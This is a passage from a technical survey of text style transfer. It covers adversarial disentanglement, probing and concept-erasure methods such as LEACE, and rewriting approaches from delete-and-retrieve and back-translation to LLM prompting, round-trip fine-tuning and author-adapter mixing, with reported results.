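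Shen and colleagues dropped the normal distribution because they wanted z to carry as much of the sentence as possible. With an encoder E, a decoder G and two collections with attribute values y₁ and y₂, their reconstruction loss is

L_rec = E[−log p_G(x₁ | y₁, E(x₁, y₁))] + E[−log p_G(x₂ | y₂, E(x₂, y₂))]

where the E before each square bracket means an average over the collection. They then added an opponent, a small network D called a discriminator. It receives z and outputs the probability that the text came from the first collection. Its loss is

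L_adv = E[−log D(E(x₁, y₁))] + E[−log(1 − D(E(x₂, y₂)))]

and the whole system plays the game

min over E and G, max over D: L_rec − λL_adv

The discriminator learns to tell the two collections apart, while the decoder learns to reproduce sentences. The encoder learns to help the decoder and to make the discriminator fail, and the adversarial weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. If the best possible discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 every time, the representations of the two collections have the same distribution, and z contains no information about the attribute.

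Shen and colleagues called this the aligned autoencoder. Their cross-aligned version compares the collections later, inside the decoder. One discriminator compares the decoder's internal states when it reproduces real positive sentences with its states when it turns negative sentences into positive ones. A second discriminator does the same in the opposite direction. Comparing whole sequences of states keeps a small mismatch in z from growing as the decoder generates a sentence word by word.

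In *Style Transfer in Text*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) gave the encoder a slightly different goal. Their classifier learns to predict the style from z, and the encoder learns to maximise the entropy of those predictions, making them as uncertain as possible. This keeps the encoder from succeeding by making the classifier confidently wrong, as it could if it were trained only to raise the classifier's loss. They tried two designs, one with a separate decoder for each style and one with a single decoder that receives a learned style vector. They tested both designs on reviews and on turning the titles of scientific papers into news headlines. Their models changed the style more often than a plain autoencoder did and preserved content about as well.

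### How good were the rewrites?

Shen and colleagues compared their cross-aligned system with that of Hu and colleagues on Yelp reviews. Judges saw each source sentence with both rewrites and said which was "semantically equivalent to the source sentence with an opposite sentiment". The cross-aligned system succeeded on 41.5 per cent of the 463 sentences and the system of Hu and colleagues on 41.0 per cent, a difference of about two sentences.

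The judges found that Hu and colleagues' system produced the target sentiment more often than the cross-aligned system (70.8 against 62.6 per cent) and wrote more fluently (3.2 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4). But it often failed to keep the source's content. For example, it turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my husband's steak was phenomenal", while the cross-aligned system wrote "my goodness was so awesome".

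According to an automatic classifier, only 48.3 per cent of rewrites from the simpler aligned autoencoder, which aligns z alone, had the target sentiment, against 78.4 per cent for the cross-aligned version. The lower score would be expected if z still contained sentiment and the decoder often relied on it instead of the label. But the scores measure only the output, and testing that explanation requires examining z itself.

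### A fresh probe recovers the sentiment

Subramanian and colleagues ran that test on a system modelled on the one by Fu and colleagues. They trained it with seven different adversarial weights and recorded how well the discriminator could predict a review's sentiment from z. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe from scratch on its representations. The probe was a small three-layer network with the same architecture as the discriminator.

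| Adversarial weight | Fresh probe accuracy (test data) | Discriminator accuracy (training data) | Probe's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 89.45% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 85.04% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 75.47% | 16 |
| 0.03 | 93.5% | 61.16% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 57.63% | 37 |
| 1 | 86.1% | 52.75% | 33 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 51.89% | 33 |

As the adversary's weight rose from 0 to 10, the discriminator's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the probe still recovered the sentiment 85.2 per cent of the time. At a weight of 0.1, the probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no adversary. A standard classifier that read the reviews themselves reached 97.7 per cent.

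The two accuracies are not perfectly comparable, because the discriminator's was measured on training data and the probe's on test data. But the probe was only about 4 points ahead without an adversary, so this mismatch can't explain the 33-point gap at the highest weight. The probe's success on new data shows that the representation still contained information about the attribute, whereas a failure might just have meant that the probe was too weak or badly trained. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that disentanglement was hard to achieve and unnecessary, and they trained their own system by back-translation instead.

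### Why did the discriminator miss it?

The discriminator has to learn while the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the encoder stores sentiment in the sign of one number in z, plus for good reviews and minus for bad ones. Once the discriminator learns this rule, the encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs. When the discriminator catches up, the encoder can swap them back or store the sentiment in another number. The discriminator may be right only half the time on average, even though z always reveals the sentiment completely. A fresh probe has an easier task because the encoder no longer changes.

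An encoder can also store an attribute in a pattern too complicated for the discriminator's architecture to detect. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the successful probe had the same architecture. The guarantee that adversarial training removes the attribute assumes the best possible discriminator at every step, and a few updates of a small network don't produce one.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found the same problem in classifiers. They trained an encoder to predict from a tweet's words whether its emojis were positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. The race labels were automatic predictions based on the tweet's words and the author's location, so they mostly reflect dialect. Both labels were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

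When the representation was trained without an adversary, a classifier trained afterwards predicted race from it with 64.5 per cent accuracy. When an adversary was used, its own accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent, but a new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0 per cent on the same data and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in training. Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. The same was true for gender and age, and when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

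Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger networks helped only in some settings. Using five adversaries at once reduced leakage of race in the emoji task to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Part of the remaining leakage may have come from rare words. Tweets that the new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder may have seen those words too few times to learn to remove the information they carry about the attribute.

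The adversary removed a larger share of the information here than in the experiment with reviews. One likely reason is that an encoder that only has to predict emojis can discard most of the wording. A style-transfer encoder has to keep enough to reproduce the whole sentence, including words like "gross" and "phenomenal" that reveal the sentiment.

### Erasing an attribute with linear algebra

Another line of work, called concept erasure, edits the representations of a finished model instead of training an encoder against an opponent. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. For an attribute with two values, a linear classifier is a vector of weights w that scores each representation x by the product wᵀx. The method trains such a classifier and replaces every x by

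x − w(wᵀx) / ‖w‖²

which makes the score zero for every text. A new linear classifier can often still find the attribute in another direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to word vectors to remove the associations that link some words with men and others with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting these associations fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still predicted them correctly 85.0 per cent of the time.

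Removing many directions from a representation can damage other information in it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, prevented linear classifiers from detecting the attribute about as well and disturbed other relations between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when the mean representation is the same for every value of the attribute. Learning nothing means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss function. One direction of the proof follows from convexity, because a linear predictor's average loss on the texts with a given attribute value is at least its loss at their mean representation.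 If all these means are the same, the predictor gives the same answer at each of them, so it can't do better than always giving that answer.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the overall mean. The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction, and W⁺ undoes this. P is the projection onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the attribute. The formula centres and whitens x, picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from x.

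With two attribute values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group means. Every text moves parallel to δ, by an amount that depends on how strongly its representation suggests one group or the other. Suppose that formal texts average +2 on one coordinate and informal texts −2, that the two groups are equally large, and that the other coordinates are uncorrelated with this one. LEACE then sets the coordinate to 0 for every text and leaves the rest alone.

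LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only the data used to compute the means and covariances. Suppose formal texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and informal ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a small neural network can learn to tell them apart by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives +1 for every formal text and −1 for every informal one.

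Linear erasure is still useful for modest aims. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to representations of Swiss court case summaries, which had formed separate clusters for German and French. The clusters merged, which makes it easier to compare documents across languages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

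### Attributes that depend on the content

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on short biographies, using representations from the language model BERT. Logistic regression, a linear method, could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

They also measured how much the classifier's success at recognising a profession differed between men and women. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. If men and women in the same profession had representations with the same distribution, the gap would be zero apart from sampling error. Some information about gender therefore remained within professions, although linear classifiers could no longer recover it from the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this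 possibility, using nurses as an example, and adapted their method by training each round's classifier on people in a single profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the two goals conflict. Their paper concerns images, but the argument applies to any representation. Return to the reviews of service and food, with service making up 70 per cent of the negative ones and 30 per cent of the positive ones. Suppose that an eraser has equalised the means within each topic, so that all service reviews have the mean m₁ and all food reviews the mean m₀, whatever their sentiment. The difference between the means of negative and positive reviews is then

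(0.7 − 0.3)(m₁ − m₀)

For sentiment to be undetectable by linear classifiers across the whole collection, this difference must be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. But then linear classifiers can't distinguish reviews about service from reviews about food. The eraser must either destroy the linear signal for topic or leave sentiment detectable among reviews on the same topic. It can avoid this tradeoff only if sentiment and topic are uncorrelated, which they seldom are in real reviews.

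He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. Within groups, the attribute that LEACE was meant to erase was still detectable in all four models. For style transfer, it makes more sense to hide sentiment within each topic, since the topic is part of the content that the rewrite should keep. But this requires someone to label the topics, and non-parallel data was appealing because nobody had to label the content.

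### Can nonlinear erasure do better?

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it would probably be at least as hard as decoding it.

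The attribute may be easier to remove from ordinary representations. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, reported settings in which probe accuracy fell almost to chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier methods on a version of BERT trained further for the task. On three datasets, nonlinear probes beat chance by 12 to 14 points even after the best of these methods. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, brought the probes close to chance by repeatedly reducing HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute. With suitable settings and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent.

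For the biographies, erasing gender from BERT's representations noticeably reduced the accuracy of profession predictions, but the loss was mild with the larger model DeepSeek when the professions were available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues infer that part of the loss depends on how a particular model mixes gender and profession, not only on how the two are related in the world.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, returned to something very close to the designs of 2017. Their encoder produces z, their decoder receives z together with the attribute, and the loss adds a reconstruction term to a penalty on dependence:

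L = L_rec + λ · HSIC(z, attribute)

HSIC replaces the discriminator with a fixed formula that compares pairs of examples, so the encoder cannot get ahead of a discriminator during training. With BERT, newly trained nonlinear probes predicted gender correctly about 56 per cent of the time, which is roughly chance, while a classifier predicted profession correctly about 74 per cent of the time. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator reached 56 per cent on profession, or 61 per cent when trained with the profession labels. With a LLaMA model, the new method kept about 81 per cent accuracy on profession, but the probes still reached about 63 per cent on gender.

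Simai and colleagues proved that a model would remove the attribute and keep everything else if it reconstructed text perfectly and its representation were fully independent of the attribute. The proof assumes that attribute and content are independent in the data. They acknowledge that otherwise some of the content reveals the attribute, so no method can remove all of the attribute and keep all of the content. In their simulations, small departures from this assumption did correspondingly small damage.

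These results show that the adversarial systems failed partly because of how they were trained, and that better training can remove much more of the attribute. The results are weaker evidence that a system could rewrite text using this method. In the biography experiments, content counts as kept if a classifier can still pick the right profession out of 28, but a rewrite also has to keep the names, places and dates.

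### Can a representation hold only the style?

Some researchers have instead tried to build a representation that keeps the style and drops the content, so that a system could take the style from one text and the content from another. Many models that produce these representations began as tools for deciding whether two texts have the same author. They learn to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart.

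This training has the same weakness as the labelled collections. Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a model can recognise many of them by topic. Wegmann and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by controlling for the conversation each text came from, since people in one conversation usually discuss the same thing. StyleDistance, a method from 2025, used a language model to write near-paraphrases that differ in chosen features of style. This is a return to parallel data, and the learned representation can exclude content only to the extent that the paraphrases keep the same meaning.

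Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, examined what such a representation contains. They collected 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use compound sentences for clarity", and had three language models answer 300,000 real questions while following different combinations of these instructions, which produced 1.8 million answers. A model trained on authorship turned each answer into a style vector, and a decoder learned to recover the instructions from the vector alone. The decoder did considerably better than language models that read the answer itself and described its style. In a plot of a sample of the vectors, answers written under the same instruction clustered even though they answered different questions.

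The vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about style, but they may also contain content. The experience with adversarial training suggests checking this by training a fresh probe to recover the question, or at least its topic, from the style vector. Clusters in a two-dimensional plot can't replace this test, because the vectors have many more dimensions and the plot can hide information that a probe would find.

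Some of the instructions also affect content as well as wording. For example, a writer who follows "Show overwhelming joy" expresses a feeling that the original answer may not have contained, so a vector that faithfully records this instruction also records part of what the text says.

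## How do systems rewrite text without separating out the content?

A system can change an attribute without first removing it from a representation of the text. Some systems replace the words that mark the attribute. Others learn by undoing their own rewrites or by restoring a style to plain paraphrases, and the newest use large language models. Each approach still needs a way to preserve the content. An invented restaurant review, "the food was terrible and the service was slow", will illustrate how each one does this and how it can fail.

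### Deleting and replacing words

Li and colleagues assumed that a few words usually carry the attribute. Their system deletes those words, treats the rest as the content, and fills the gaps with words that suit the target value. To find the words to delete, it counts how often each phrase of up to four words occurs in the labelled collections. The salience of a phrase u for an attribute value v is

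s(u, v) = (count of u in texts with value v + λ) / (count of u in all other texts + λ)

The constant λ, set to 1, keeps rare phrases from scoring too high. A phrase that occurs once in negative reviews and never in positive ones scores 2, whereas without λ its score would be infinite. The system deletes a phrase if its salience exceeds a threshold, which is 15 for Yelp reviews.

Suppose that "terrible" occurs 90 times in negative reviews and 4 times in positive ones. Its salience for negative sentiment is (90 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 18.2, which is above the threshold, so the system deletes it. If "slow" occurs 60 times in negative reviews and 9 times in positive ones, it scores 61 / 10 = 6.1, which is below the threshold, so it stays. The rewritten sentence might be "the food was delicious and the service was slow", which still contains a complaint. Lowering the threshold to 6 would delete "slow"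 too, along with more words that just happen to be more common in one collection. Users can change the threshold without retraining the system.

The formula compares raw counts, although the positive Yelp collection had 270,000 sentences and the negative one 180,000. To be deleted at a threshold of 15, a negative phrase has to be about 22 times as common per sentence in negative reviews as in positive ones, while a positive phrase has to be only 10 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The deletion step is therefore more likely to miss complaints than praise.

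To fill the gap, the system finds a positive sentence whose remaining words resemble those of the source, and takes the phrases that were deleted from that sentence. A simple version pastes them in. The best version, Delete-and-Retrieve, gives them and the source's remaining words to a neural decoder to smooth the grammar. The decoder learns by rebuilding each training sentence from its remaining words and its deleted phrases. It could do this by merely stitching the two together, so Li and colleagues replaced one in ten of the deleted phrases with a similar one, such as "very rude" in place of "was very rude".

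The decoder receives the source's own words, which helps preserve the content, but it doesn't receive the deleted ones. For the review "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service", a version without retrieval produced "we sit down and we got some great and quick service". Delete-and-Retrieve produced "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service". This output is positive about the place but gives no opinion of the service, probably because the retrieved sentence was about something else.

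Crowd workers rated the rewrites for grammar, content and attribute, and a rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three. On Yelp, Delete-and-Retrieve succeeded 29 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the best adversarial system and 75 per cent for human writers. The human writers didn't edit quite as the method assumes. They kept only 61 per cent of the words the system had classed as content, though most of the changes Li and colleagues inspected involved synonyms or unimportant words. They also sometimes kept a sentiment word and changed the words around it, as when "don't like" became "like".

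Deletion is itself a kind of disentanglement, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Deep Generative Models*, point out. They describe both approaches with one formula:

p(x′ | x, y′) = ∫ p(c | x) p(x′ | c, y′) dc

Here x is the source, y′ is the target value, and x′ is the rewrite. The content c can be a vector, as in the adversarial systems, or a sentence with gaps. Jiang and colleagues built a version that learns which words to mask, so it needs no threshold.

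Even a learned mask can't fully separate sentiment from content, because words like "tasty" and "thrilling" carry both. Li and colleagues relied on the neighbouring words to make up for this. After "the chicken was", for example, a decoder can choose "bland" over "rude". But if the system deletes "undercooked" from "the fish was undercooked", the remaining words don't show that the complaint was about the cooking.

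### Learning to undo a rewrite

Subramanian and colleagues, whose probe had recovered sentiment from supposedly clean representations, let the sentiment stay there. Their decoder learns to overrule it when it receives a different label. The loss has two parts:

L = λ_AE · Σ −log p(x | e(x_c), y) + λ_BT · Σ −log p(x | e(x̃), y)

The encoder is e, and y is the true label of the text x. The first part uses x_c, a damaged copy of x with some words missing and others out of order. If the damage removes "terrible" from the example, the label "negative" helps the decoder guess the missing word, so the decoder learns to use the label.

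The second part uses x̃, the model's own rewrite of x with a randomly chosen label. Given the label "positive", the model might write "the food was great and the service was fast". It then receives this rewrite with the label "negative" and learns to return the original review. This method is called back-translation, and researchers had already used it to translate between languages without parallel data. Each training pair has an artificial source and a real review as its target. Subramanian and colleagues kept λ_BT at 1 and lowered λ_AE from 1 to 0 over the first 300,000 training steps, after which the model trained only on back-translation.

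The words of the rewrite are usually the best clue to the original, so the model learns to carry content from its input to its output, and it does the same when it makes the next rewrites. However, the loss does not measure whether x̃ has the attribute specified by the random label. If the model copies the review, it can easily recover the original from the copy.

A decoder is especially likely to copy the source text when it can look up a separate vector for every word. Subramanian and colleagues therefore merged the vectors in windows of w words, keeping the largest value in each coordinate. With w = 1, the vectors stay the same, and the model tends to copy words or replace them one at a time. With a window as long as the text, the decoder receives a single vector, which makes it easier to change the attribute but also to lose content. They settled on w = 5. In the example, one vector would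 cover "the food was terrible and" and another "the service was slow". These would give the decoder the rough content of each half without letting it copy word by word.

Different window sizes and sampling settings gave different balances on the Yelp test sentences of Li and colleagues:

| System | Rewrites with the target sentiment | Overlap with human rewrites (Bleu) |
|---|---|---|
| Source left unchanged | 13% | 30.6 |
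| Delete-and-Retrieve | 79% | 16.0 |
| Back-translation, first setting | 87% | 14.6 |
| Back-translation, second setting | 85% | 24.2 |
| Back-translation, third setting | 74% | 31.2 |

The second setting beat Delete-and-Retrieve on both measures. Human judges also preferred back-translation, choosing it 54.4 per cent of the time and Delete-and-Retrieve 20.8 per cent, with no preference in the rest. They rated back-translation 3.67 out of 5 for content and 4.07 for fluency, compared with 3.16 and 3.33 for Delete-and-Retrieve. They recognised the target sentiment in 69.7 per cent of the back-translation rewrites and 64.1 per cent of the Delete-and-Retrieve ones.

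Back-translation accounted for much of this. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered the share of rewrites with the target sentiment from 80 to 69 per cent and the overlap from 25.8 to 16.4. Adding an adversary to the full system did not improve it.

The system also invents details when it rewrites longer reviews. One customer loved the frozen hot chocolate and promised to come back for some food. In the negative version, the customer will "stick with the coffee shop next door". The system also turned a complaint about an underwhelming restaurant in Las Vegas into praise for "the best and most authentic indian food in vegas". Neither original review mentioned a coffee shop or Indian food. The loss does little to prevent this, because the model can learn to discard an added detail when it reconstructs the original.

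### Paraphrasing the style away

Krishna and colleagues, who want every rewrite to be a paraphrase, made paraphrasing part of the mechanism. Their system, STRAP, first turns a sentence x into a plain paraphrase z = f_para(x). A second model learns to turn the paraphrases of sentences in one style back into the originals. If it learns from formal sentences, it becomes a model that makes plain text formal. To rewrite a new sentence s in style j, STRAP applies the two models in turn:

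s̄ = f_inv,j(f_para(s))

The researchers left out sentiment because a text with the opposite opinion isn't a paraphrase of the original, so the example review needs a different target here, such as formality. The first model might paraphrase the review as "the meal was awful and they took ages to serve us". The second might return "The meal was of poor quality, and the staff took a considerable time to serve us", which keeps both complaints.

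The paraphraser has to change a sentence a great deal, or the original style will survive. Krishna and colleagues started with 50 million sentence pairs that others had made by machine translation. They removed pairs that shared too many words, had too similar a word order or differed too much in meaning. They used the remaining 75,000 to train the paraphraser, a version of the language model GPT-2.

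In a test on 11 styles, including tweets, the Bible and the works of James Joyce, a classifier recognised the style of 88.9 per cent of the original sentences but only 42.5 per cent of the paraphrases. However, a classifier retrained on paraphrases reached 65.8 per cent, so much of the style was still detectable. STRAP can tolerate some leftover style because its second model has learned to write only in the target style.

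On formality, human judges accepted 76.0 per cent of STRAP's rewrites as paraphrases of the source, compared with 22.7 per cent for a version of the back-translation system by Subramanian and colleagues. A classifier found the target style slightly more often in the back-translation system's outputs (77.3 per cent) than in STRAP's (71.3 per cent). STRAP's rewrites matched the target style, kept the meaning and were fluent in 41.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.3 per cent for the back-translation system. The gap is wide partly because paraphrase is a strict standard that back-translation was not designed to meet.

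The first step is also where STRAP loses content. The second model doesn't receive the source, so it can't restore anything the paraphrase left out. The paraphrase of "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" dropped the carbon, and the final version was "Machine made of straw." In another case, the paraphraser treated "importuned", meaning pestered, as "import", and the final version became a question about whether someone had tried to import a man. Skipping the paraphrase when rewriting preserved more meaning, but on formality it cut the share of outputs in the target style from 67.7 to 27.5 per cent.

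### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can rewrite a text when given the whole source and a plain instruction. Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) were among the first to do this, in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Given only an instruction, LaMDA's conversational version often replied with something other than a rewrite, such as a compliment on the user's writing. The researchers therefore put examples of several unrelated rewriting tasks before the instruction, which showed what kind of answer to give without demonstrating the target style. The share of unusable replies fell from 25.4 to 0.6 per cent.

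The method works for targets with no labelled dataset, such as "more melodramatic" or "include a metaphor". Professional raters scored the results almost as highly as the researchers' own rewrites, though the raters were told not to penalise changes of meaning that the target required.

The method relied only on the model's general tendencies to preserve the content, and in 2021 one of those tendencies was to add details. Source sentences averaged 66 characters and their rewrites 107. When the researchers asked for a more descriptive version of a sentence about an old man in a brown coat, the model added snow, a telephone booth and late afternoon sun. Such additions may suit a novelist, but a rewrite of the example review could mention a rude waiter who isn't in the original.

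On Yelp reviews, LaMDA's conversational version produced the target sentiment in 90.6 per cent of cases, compared with 85.9 per cent for one of the best trained systems. Its score for overlap with human rewrites was only 10.4, compared with 55.1 for the trained system. Reif and colleagues attributed the low overlap to information the model had added. Raters also gave its rewrites high scores for formality and melodrama even when the instruction had only asked for a paraphrase.

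Later work tried to improve the prompt. A user may have a sample of the target style but no name for it, so the model needs a description of what to imitate. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* bases its prompts on a register analysis, which describes how the sample's language suits its situation and purpose. It reports that these prompts change the style more strongly and preserve meaning better than earlier prompts.

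### Fine-tuning on round-trip translations

Fine-tuning a language model to rewrite text requires matched pairs of sentences, which *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) produces by machine translation. It takes sentences in the target style, translates them into German or Chinese, and translates them back. Translation systems tend towards generic phrasing, so the results have much the same content but less of the original style. The model then learns to turn each generic version into the original.

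The idea resembles STRAP, but both parts are much larger. Liu and Koehn trained the translation systems on 1.13 billion German-English and 241 million English-Chinese sentence pairs. Their rewriting model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones called an adapter. In both training and use, the prompts also included similar example pairs and, where relevant, the target style's preferred terms and names.

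A new sentence goes through the same round trip before the model rewrites it, so that it resembles the training inputs. The example review would probably come back almost unchanged because its wording is already plain, while a version full of slang would change more.

Liu and Koehn compared their system with two baselines. One was the same Llama model, prompted with five examples but not fine-tuned. The other was a smaller translation-style model that learned to correct the round-trip text. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style, and the second is the overlap with a human reference:

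| System | Expert medical | Shakespeare | Formal | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source left unchanged | 10.7% / 14.01 | 0.9% / 15.35 | 14.9% / 16.54 | 1.2% / 20.03 |
| Prompted Llama | 39.6% / 9.58 | 77.1% / 12.79 | 52.1% / 19.34 | 79.2% / 21.35 |
| Correction model | 67.2% / 12.21 | 69.3% / 11.90 | 43.5% / 17.74 | 72.0% / 17.35 |
| RT-SFT, no round trip in use | 67.1% / 14.55 | 73.1% / 18.69 | 55.6% / 26.62 | 90.2% / 20.21 |
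| RT-SFT, full | 76.3% / 13.79 | 84.2% / 17.35 | 61.2% / 24.17 | 91.2% / 19.91 |

Fine-tuning helped most with medical writing, where the style depends on specialised vocabulary that a model can't learn from a few examples. The last two rows show that the round trip raised the style score and lowered the overlap in all four domains. Liu and Koehn attribute the lower overlap to some loss of meaning in translation. They ran each experiment once and do not interpret differences in style accuracy below two percentage points, so the one-point gain for non-toxic text may be noise.

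Translation errors can also do harm during training. If a round trip drops "of carbon" from a sentence in the target collection, the training pair has a source without the phrase and a target with it, so the model learns to add a fact that its input doesn't contain. Liu and Koehn observed such errors in the training data and tried to reduce them by processing the data afterwards.

### Rewarding the right intensity

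The methods so far treat sentiment as either positive or negative, but a user may want a three-star version of a one-star review. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, first asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite reviews at each of the five star levels. They kept the rewrites that a classifier placed at the requested level, and used them to fine-tune a model with 783 million parameters. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own versions and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score was

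R = 0.5 · R_sent + 0.3 · R_lex + 0.2 · R_cons

R_sent is the probability that a classifier gives to the target level. R_lex measures how closely the vocabulary resembles that of real reviews at this level, and R_cons measures how well the rewrite matches the source. R_cons has the smallest weight, so a rewrite with perfect style and no trace of the source could score 0.8 out of 1. Gu and colleagues chose the weights by importance, without testing alternatives, and write that consistency was not the core focus of their study.

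Another flaw is that their consistency score penalizes invented words but not omissions. The score averages the similarity between each word of the rewrite and its closest match in the source. If the rewrite of the example were just "the food was terrible", every word would have a close match, so dropping the complaint about the service would barely lower the score.

Reinforcement learning made little difference to the star ratings. On average over the five levels, the prompted GPT-4o-mini missed the target by 0.306 stars, the fine-tuned model by 0.223 and the final model, after reinforcement learning, by 0.219. The last gain is doubtful because the paper gives an average rating of 4.9374 for "very positive", which is 0.063 below five stars, but lists the miss as 0.037. With 0.063, the gain disappears. Overlap with the source rose from 45.2 to 47.8 per cent, so the consistency score may have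 helped despite its small weight.

GPT-4o-mini came closer to the target than the final model did for "negative" and "neutral", but these figures compare the target with an average rating, so an equal mix of two-star and four-star reviews would count as neutral. The baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because its prompt only named the target level, while the prompt used to make the training data explained what the levels meant.

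The benefits were clearer for readability. Gu and colleagues rewrote news summaries for four reading levels, from elementary school to college, and measured their readability with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence and word length. GPT-4o-mini missed the target score by 15.4 points, the fine-tuned model by 8.8 and the final model by 5.9.

The researchers also print a restaurant review rewritten at each reading level, and its content changes in ways that the reading level didn't require. The original says that the staff are efficient, but in the elementary version they are "very helpful" and in the middle-school version they are "always friendly". The original recommends ordering a pitcher of beer, but the college version says that "it is imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager".

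### Mixing adapters to imitate an author

The style of one author is harder to learn because there may be only a few pages to learn from. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, begin with ten authors whose books supply more than 2,000 passages each. A large model paraphrases these passages into neutral prose, and a separate LoRA adapter for each author learns to restore the original. For a new author with only 16 passages, the system picks the adapters of the most similar authors and mixes them. The change to a weight matrix in layer j of the model is

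ΔW = Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ · Aᵢ Bᵢ

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the adapter matrices of author i, and Mᵢⱼ says how much that author counts in that layer. Mᵢⱼ can be negative, which suppresses an author's habits. This matters a great deal, since the combined score for style and meaning fell from 0.34 to 0.01 when the researchers allowed only weights of zero or more. With four adapters, the system has to learn just 128 numbers for each new author, which takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

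Reinforcement learning sets these numbers, with the reward

S = √(T × MIS)

T measures how far the rewrite moves towards the target author's style. MIS, the mutual implication score, estimates whether the source and rewrite imply each other. Because the reward is a product, a rewrite that loses all of the content gets a reward of zero, however good its style is. MIS should also catch omissions, because it checks implication in both directions. For example, "The food was terrible and the service was slow" implies "the food was terrible", but the shorter sentence doesn't imply the longer one.

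Thillainathan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of source and target authors. Their baselines included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025 and which received the 16 passages as examples. TinyStyler works from style vectors, and ASTRAPOP rewrites a neutral paraphrase.

| System | Style (T) | Meaning (MIS) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
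| ASTRAPOP | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

GPT-5.1 preserved meaning almost as well as AuthorMix but moved only half as far towards the target style. AuthorMix had an advantage because it was trained on these measures, but it also led on measures not used in its training, with a combined score of 0.50 against 0.45 for ASTRAPOP and 0.39 for GPT-5.1. The reward alone doesn't explain the result, because ASTRAPOP's score for meaning stayed at or below 0.62 when the researchers retrained it with the same reward. A likely reason is that AuthorMix needs a neutral paraphrase only in training and works directly from the source when it rewrites.

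Human judges rated 50 rewrites from each system. For meaning, they gave AuthorMix 1.61 out of 2, GPT-5.1 1.51 and ASTRAPOP 0.99. The difference between AuthorMix and GPT-5.1 was not statistically significant. The evidence on style is weaker, because the judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict and their style ratings did not correlate with T.

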